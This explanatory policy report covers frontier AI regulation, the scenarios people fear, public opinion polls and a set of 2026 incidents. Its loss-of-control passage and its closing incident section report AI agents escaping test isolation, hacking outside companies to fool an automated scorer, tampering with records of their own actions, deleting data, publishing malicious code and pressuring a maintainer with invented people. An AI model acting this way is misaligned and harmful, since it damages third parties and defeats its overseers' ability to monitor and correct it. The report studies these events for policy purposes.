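# Public concern about advanced AI and how legislators can set rules for responsible development

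## Feared scenarios and the tools lawmakers have

Frontier AI regulation is governments' effort to set rules for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It grew out of fears, held by some AI researchers and executives of these companies and by many members of the public, that such systems could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping the control of the people who run them. Governments first met to discuss the problem in 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Since then, the European Union has imposed obligations on frontier developers, California and New York have enacted their own laws, and members of the US Congress have introduced several bills.

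### How companies build and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of work, such as writing a program, summarising a court ruling or planning an experiment. Because the most capable models keep changing, several laws rely on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can measure in advance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text as *California SB 53* (2025).

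*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training an AI model. Developers first collect and filter a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns patterns in that data. This produces the weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Because developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, they cannot fully predict it and have to discover much of it by testing. Engineers then connect the model to other software. With memory, a web browser and the ability to run code, it becomes an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

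A company can release an AI model by keeping the weights on its own computers and selling access, limiting access to approved customers, or widening access gradually. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats these options as suited to different levels of risk. The company can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but nobody can then recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards.

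### Danger before release

Product law usually applies once a company puts something on the market. For a frontier model that may be late, because the company is often its first heavy user. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to participants in a 2025 expert workshop, researchers commonly start working with new models before the public can. This use has grown quickly. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI systems wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026, according to figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

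A model can be riskier when used inside the company that developed it than when sold to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. They also note that internal systems may have permission to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An employee could misuse that access deliberately or cause damage with a careless instruction. Internal models can also cause harm outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Someone who steals the model's weights gets it without any filters the company would have put around a public product.

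Outsiders see very little of the AI systems that companies use only internally, because these systems don't generate the user complaints, press coverage and independent research that public products do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial protocols before testing begins. SB 53 requires some disclosure about internal use. Its main transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to third parties, but large developers must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers still lack the information to measure these risks, and proposes specific items for companies to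 report.

### Four kinds of feared scenario

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk largely by size, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Sorting the scenarios by how they would happen is more useful for writing rules, because a law can only interrupt a chain of events at a particular step.

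The first kind is help with biological or chemical weapons. An attacker would have to work out a method, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent and release it. Much of the relevant information is already public, but most people lack the ability to interpret it and the practical skill scientists gain in the laboratory. The fear is that a model could supply both. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, a 2025 OpenAI model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. AI agents can also operate specialised biological design software for people who could not use it themselves. The later steps of obtaining regulated materials and carrying out difficult laboratory work remain physical, so authorities that police laboratories and suppliers can intervene there without changes to AI law.

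Large cyberattacks follow a well-known sequence. The attacker surveys a target, finds a flaw in its software, writes code to exploit the flaw, gets in, stays in, and then steals or destroys. AI can speed up several of these steps, especially finding flaws and writing code. If it can carry out the whole sequence, a shortage of skilled people will no longer limit how many attacks one group can run. Intrusions can become catastrophic if they hit a critical target, such as a power grid, or if there are enough of them. Defenders also need to find flaws in order to repair them, so a blanket ban on using AI for this would hurt them too. A legal definition can also cover only part of a scenario. SB 53's cyberattack clause, for example, covers only conduct by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," so it appears to exclude attacks in which a criminal directs a model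 step by step.

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say the system must be capable enough to undermine control, have a tendency to do so, and have the opportunity. The tendency could come from a person's instructions, but more often the concern is misalignment, in which training leaves a model with goals nobody intended. In a simple experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The fear with a more capable system is that training instils a wrong goal, tests fail to reveal it because the model recognises them as tests, and the developer then grants the system access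 to money, computers or infrastructure. The system could then use that access to avoid correction, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere. A rule could address the testing, the access, or the means of shutting the system down.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI. They calculate that if systems reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top scientists. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, which they write as *r*. Improvements get harder to find as research goes on, and if *r* is below 1, this difficulty outweighs the added research effort and progress fades. Progress continues at a steady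 pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months could all interrupt the loop.

The danger of faster, automated AI research is that it could weaken oversight. Toner and colleagues identify two ways this happens: people understand less of the research, and they have less time to react to its results. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. On reaction time, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that human and institutional responses may not speed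 up along with the technology. A joint statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, reproduced in the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, raises the same concern and suggests that society may need the option to gain more time.

Self-improvement would also make the other three dangers arrive sooner, by producing more capable models before anyone had prepared for them. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks covers weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and other serious crimes, and evasion of control. It omits recursive self-improvement, which the law addresses only indirectly, through its duties on internal use.

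### Harms people already suffer

AI is already causing other harms. Criminals use it for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Automated systems can discriminate when they help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companion chatbots have tens of millions of users, some of them children, and Bengio and colleagues report increased loneliness among a small share of users. In evidence up to the end of 2025, they also found no effect of AI on overall employment, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

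Lawmakers have to divide their time between present harms and possible catastrophes. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) described some states considering bills on frontier models while others turned to companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Present harms leave victims, court records and statistics, so a legislature can let people sue, watch the results and adjust. A law against catastrophe has to work before the event, using evidence from tests and near misses. It applies to the few companies that train frontier models, whereas responsibility for a discriminatory hiring tool usually falls on the employer or the vendor. The division is not always strict. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine bills, laws and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US frontier bills cover only mass-casualty or billion-dollar events, while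 the EU's code for frontier developers also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### The tools, from weakest to strongest

A hearing, the mildest tool a legislature has, puts executives and experts on the public record but doesn't require anyone to change anything. Similarly, a simple or concurrent resolution in Congress can express a view but cannot make law. Statements of principle go a little further because signatories publicly commit to a description of the problem. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, for instance, governments agreed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI.

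Companies have made voluntary commitments to act on principles for responsible AI development. Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests some models before release under agreements with their developers. No statute requires companies to sign these agreements.

Disclosure laws place the first binding duties on developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, their written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, though they largely choose what it commits them to. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An audit duty adds a check by an outsider. Illinois legislators approved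 one in 2026. California legislators dropped a similar duty from SB 53 before passing it, and the final law only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

Binding standards leave companies less choice, because a public authority decides what adequate safety requires. The EU's AI Act moves in this direction by requiring developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties so broadly that a separate, voluntary code of practice supplies the detail.

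Under a licensing system, a company must wait for government approval before it can proceed. OpenAI publicly favoured licensing for powerful models in 2023. A government can also create something similar without a statute, as the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The group cites export controls that removed two Anthropic models from public access in June 2026, and OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the launch of its next model at the government's request. The episode suggests that a scheme called "voluntary" can still put strong pressure on companies if the government holds a threat in reserve.

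Prohibition is the strictest tool. A legislature can ban a particular use, a model, or an activity such as training above a certain size, either permanently or until developers meet some condition. A milder option, which Chan and colleagues suggest policymakers consider, is to limit how far capabilities may increase within a given period. Another is to require that developers be able to shut a model down completely. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included this requirement, but CSIS did not find it in the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

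Stricter rules also require more government staff and expertise. An agency can receive reports with a modest staff, but to grant or refuse a licence it needs people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe.

### From bill to rule

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how a bill usually becomes federal law. A member introduces the bill, and it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. The committee may hold a hearing. It then debates amendments in a markup session and votes whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The House can usually pass it by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, vote to end it, so most bills need support from both parties. Both chambers must agree on identical text. The president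 then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. State bills go through a broadly similar process before reaching the governor.

Statutes often leave the details to an agency. A federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, considers the responses and issues a final rule, which binds companies much as the statute does. Courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the authority the statute gave the agency, so lawmakers must decide how much to delegate when they draft the statute. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that accept a federal incident-reporting regime in place of the state's. It also requires the Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model" every year, but only the Legislature can enact the changes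 the department recommends.

### The questions in order

A legislator who wants to use any of these tools faces a run of decisions, most of which narrow the next.

1. What does the public want, and how firmly does it want it?
2. Do the worst-case scenarios justify action now?
3. Which principles should guide a law, and what would each look like as a duty that someone can enforce?
4. Are voluntary commitments enough, or must the rules bind?
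5. Which developers and models should the rules cover?
6. What must those developers do, and what penalty follows if they fail?
7. Who checks compliance, and which public body holds authority?
8. When may government stop, license or slow development?
9. Which decisions belong to states, which to the national government and which to international bodies?
10. How can the bill win enough votes, and who will revise the law as the technology changes?

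## Finding out what the public wants

Polls show that Americans are more worried about AI than excited by it, and that large majorities want rules for the companies that build it. These results aren't enough to base a bill on, because people may worry about AI without wanting a law, want a law without having a view on licensing, or favour licensing without caring enough for it to affect their vote. Pollsters need separate questions for worry, support for regulation in general, support for a particular measure, and salience, meaning how much an issue counts when people choose a candidate. News reports often present answers to one of these questions as evidence about another.

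### How much the question matters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys on AI. It includes only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, for instance by dialling random phone numbers or writing to random addresses. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and the results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll Roser cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

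The answers a poll offers also make a large difference to its results. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac University had asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. A reader could conclude from the Pew poll alone that one American in eleven likes AI, or from the Quinnipiac poll alone that one in three does. Much of the gap probably comes from Pew's middle answer, though Pew also asked about feelings while Quinnipiac asked about effects.

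In all five surveys, negative answers outnumbered positive ones. The public therefore does seem to lean negative, though the margin depends heavily on the question.

Trends also need careful reading. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Concern therefore appears to have risen steeply if measured from 2021, but barely changed if measured from 2023. Pew also worded the 2021 question differently, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after a short definition. Gallup (2026), using other questions, found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, as Semafor reported.

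A poll's margin of error accounts only for chance in the selection of respondents. Fox News warns readers of its own polls that question wording and order can also influence the results.

### Worry

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

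Other pollsters got similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that also allowed "not sure". In it, 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure. Compared with the AP-NORC figures, this suggests that people without a firm view tend to choose "about right" or "too slow" when they can't answer "not sure", although two surveys seven months apart can't prove it. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying too fast in May. Fox News found 6 in 10 registered voters saying so about the use of AI, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which only half of voters did. A fair reading is that somewhere between half and 70% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and very few want it to go faster.

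Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, contains the most dramatic result of the autumn. Quinnipiac asked a national sample of adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The widely reported 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but the question was about what AI "could potentially" do, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a different poll in which about two-thirds warned of a "moderate risk". Legislators cannot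 learn from either figure how likely people think a catastrophe is, or how soon they expect one.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more afraid of humans using AI to harm humanity or of autonomous AI agents doing so. More people feared humans using AI, by 52% to 33%. This matters for drafting laws because SB 53's cyberattack clause appears to omit attacks that a person closely directs, which are closer to what most people fear.

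Whether the worry is bipartisan also depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. AP-NORC found a larger gap on pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was moving too quickly. The parties were further apart on strong concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Republican voters lean the same way as Democratic ones, but fewer seem to feel strongly, so a Republican member who votes for a frontier AI bill may please constituents without earning much credit.

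Legislators outside the United States shouldn't rely on American polls, because attitudes toward AI vary by country. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a related Gallup finding. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, so familiarity with AI doesn't reliably reduce concern.

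### Support for rules in general

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of adults said it was important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI, including 74% who said very important. Few laws have that kind of support, and a good part of it comes from how vague the word is. A guardrail could be anything from a label on a chatbot to a ban on training, so each respondent could imagine the version they liked.

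Another question in the same poll is more useful because it included a duty, if a vague one, and a drawback. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 86% were in favour and 9% against. Asked to choose, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% did the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which about 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to managing risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Competition with China is President Trump's stated reason for opposing a slowdown, so these respondents had heard a version of the main objection and most still chose caution.

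AP-NORC instead asked people to rate the importance of several government aims. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Such ratings show roughly how people rank these aims, but not what they would give up, because a respondent may call every aim very important.

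Some people want more regulation of almost everything, so it helps to compare AI with other industries. A polling memo from Public Citizen (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites a September 2024 YouGov survey that asked about 40 industries. More respondents wanted increased regulation of AI (72%) than of any other industry. Public Citizen had an incentive to pick a favourable result, but the ranking is still informative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a nationally representative survey, found that 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

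People are much less sure who should write and enforce the rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Fox News' poll, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked people who should decide how the most capable systems develop. AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. The public seems to want outside supervision by someone with expertise and no stake in the product, though this would be difficult to set up.

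### Support for a particular measure

When pollsters ask about a specific measure, the answers depend on what else the question mentions. The clearest evidence comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10–11 June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, a group that argues for stronger oversight. The survey paired the same policies with different alternatives. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll that kept the policy the same and added a drawback.

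| Proposal | What the question set beside it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% |
| New data centre nearby | No stated cost | 37% |
| New data centre nearby | $5 more a month on energy bills | 23% |
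| New data centre nearby | $50 more a month on energy bills | 12% |

An advocate of a ban could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer one, and an opponent could report 21% from the same survey. The institute reads the higher figure as a rejection of having no rules, and the second pairing supports that reading. In the Politico poll, a cost of $5 a month removed more than a third of the support for a data centre. That should worry anyone relying on polls about frontier AI, because pollsters rarely attach a price to a safety rule.

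Polls on a pause show the same effect. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. The question opened with "Some experts have proposed", mentioned no experts who disagreed, and offered no milder option. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that month that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who support a pause would evidently prefer a milder option if pollsters offered one.

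Poll results are also hard to interpret when a question bundles measures together. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of likely voters in a Data for Progress poll agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The proposal would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body sets rules, and would also ban superintelligence. The result doesn't show which part people liked. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) used a cruder technique, putting frightening examples in the question itself. It asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users, and 63% said yes.

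The AI Policy Institute's best-known finding is that 86% of respondents want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act have cited it in support of their bill. Respondents could agree with the statement, disagree, or say they weren't sure, and 6% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, and it is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch without being given one. The institute included an objection in most of its other policy questions, but not in this one. It also acknowledges that the question didn't specify a mechanism.

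The statement left out most of what a legislator would have to decide, including who could order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long, and what would happen to a hospital or business that depended on the model. The word "guaranteed" also implies that engineers know how to make shutdown reliable, but the institute notes that researchers treat this as an open problem. If a company has published a model's weights, nobody can switch off every copy. The 86% is good evidence that voters dislike the idea of a machine nobody can stop, but legislators can infer little from it about support for any particular shutdown law.

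The survey still deserves some credit. The institute published its full question wording and included results unwelcome to campaigners for a ban. Its use of an opt-in panel is a real weakness, though the institute had YouGov repeat some of the questions in 2023 and got similar answers. The most useful finding for a legislator may be that 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight versions of the question. 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them do so until Congress acts, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

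### Whether AI changes votes

There is much less evidence about whether concern about AI affects how people vote. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published four days before the November 2026 midterms, reported a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But people can oppose this without basing their vote on it. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, which is mostly a prediction about other people. According to Public Citizen's memo, voters overwhelmingly favour candidates who support AI regulation, but a question about one issue can't show how much it matters to voters compared with prices, health care or party loyalty.

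AI may have carried less weight in the election than the polls on worry suggest. People trusted the two parties almost equally, so a voter alarmed about AI had no obvious party to reward. People also expect AI to be worse for others than for themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected one on themselves.

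AI entered the campaigns through data centres, which Ortutay and Sanders say took a prominent role in major races. Data centres are local and visible, and voters connect them with their electricity bills. In the Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%). A candidate who won votes by opposing a data centre has a mandate on land and electricity use, but only a doubtful one on testing frontier models. Campaign spending by AI companies and their critics is no better a guide to what the public wants, since it measures how much donors care.

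Stronger evidence would come from asking voters, without prompting, which issue mattered most to them, or from comparing similar districts where candidates did and didn't campaign on AI. Without such evidence, a legislator should assume that voters will approve of a sensible frontier AI law and that few will punish anyone for failing to pass it.

### Catastrophe and present harms

Some critics of frontier AI bills argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms such as discrimination and fraud. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this claim, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers then measured how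 much each group worried about different risks. If the critics were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about immediate harms.

The catastrophe headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms, whichever headlines they had seen. This is good evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't distract the public from immediate harms. Legislatures could still be distracted, because a committee has a fixed number of hearing days to divide between the two.

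### What officials think

Few surveys put the same questions about AI to legislators and voters, and the nearest evidence comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. A majority favoured federal oversight. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but Republican officials moved to majority support between the two surveys. The pattern among voters is similar. Many officials also felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, and state legislators with few staff may well feel the same about technical details such as a threshold of 10^26 operations.

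Politicians can also misjudge their own voters. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) found that state-level politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. The study wasn't about AI, but if the same error holds here, legislators may be underestimating support for regulation in their districts, and a well-designed local poll would be worth its cost.

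### How far opinion should bind

One argument for following public opinion is that if a model helps to cause a disaster, the victims will include people who never chose to use it. How much danger to accept in return for faster medical research is also a question of values, and an engineer's answer counts for no more than a truck driver's. Deferring to experts may mean deferring to AI companies, since they employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. Experts also disagree, so a legislator who follows them still has to choose which ones.

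However, people often answer questions about policies they first heard of a few seconds earlier. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research by the policy institute GovAI, found that familiarity with AI was growing but still uneven. When support for a ban moves from 63% to 21% because the poll offers a different alternative, a legislator can't simply follow it. A majority can also ask for something that doesn't exist, such as a guaranteed off switch, and requiring one by law won't make it work. One old argument for representative government is that legislators can spend more time on the details than voters can.

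Poll answers are fairly stable when the question concerns priorities, such as caution over speed or required review over voluntary review, but unstable when it concerns specific measures, such as a ban or a pause. A legislator who ignores the stable answers ought to explain why. Polling gives much less help in choosing measures, so legislators have to base that choice on evidence about how the dangers arise and which rules would reduce them.

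## Deciding whether worst-case scenarios justify action now

Polls suggest that voters would accept a frontier AI law, but polls can't show whether the feared disasters are likely enough to justify one. Whether a law is justified depends on how good the evidence is, how legislators should decide when it is inconclusive, and the consequences of acting too early or too late. People who agree about the evidence often still disagree about the law because they use different decision rules or weigh those consequences differently.

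### What experts think

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out on 3 February 2026, is the broadest summary of the science. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. Legislators can therefore cite it without relying on a company or a campaign group, but the law blog Inside Privacy points out that it makes no specific recommendations. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the experts thought progress up to 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate, and warned that tests before release don't always predict how a system behaves in real use. The incidents of summer 2026, several months after the experts finished, supported their warning about tests.

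Estimates of the probability of disaster vary widely. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute got lower estimates from a tournament it ran in 2022. Its "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting ordinary events, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

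It's hard to know whom to believe, because nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. The institute later scored the tournament's short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low figure somewhat less, although misjudging how fast AI improves doesn't rule out being right about its danger. All these estimates also predate the 2026 incidents.

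Most bills concern disasters much smaller than extinction. An event that just crosses SB 53's threshold, such as one that kills 51 people, is surely much more likely than extinction. Legislators who find talk of extinction far-fetched can still think a frontier AI law is worthwhile.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also entered four accounts on four publicly available services. OpenAI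 found no effect on its own customers' data.

No person told the models to do this. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, by their account, the agents had already found a way to cheat on the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions. None of this helped them, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat.

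OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The incident is strong evidence that current models can defeat technical barriers, work together in large numbers and escape notice for days. The agents were trying to pass a test, so it isn't evidence of an AI system seeking power for its own sake. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software the company uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about models inside the company, where OpenAI had not applied the same protections.

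Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. At least two of the incidents caused real harm. One model mistook a real company for the fictional target, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

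Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures because the models, in their written reasoning, treated the internet as a simulation. It changed its view after further experiments. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that excused finishing its task, but found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal evidence.

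The third case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

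AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so no model escaped. It had also misconfigured some runs, which made the task appear impossible by legitimate means, but the model misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also found that models from other companies behaved similarly.

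Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, takes a more sceptical view of the failures at the AI companies, blaming them on faulty test environments that he thinks years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents well, and Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked. It fits OpenAI's less well, because the company had tested its barrier and the models got through by exploiting flaws nobody knew about. Better monitoring might still have helped. OpenAI thinks the monitoring system it was using by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though by then the company knew what to look for.

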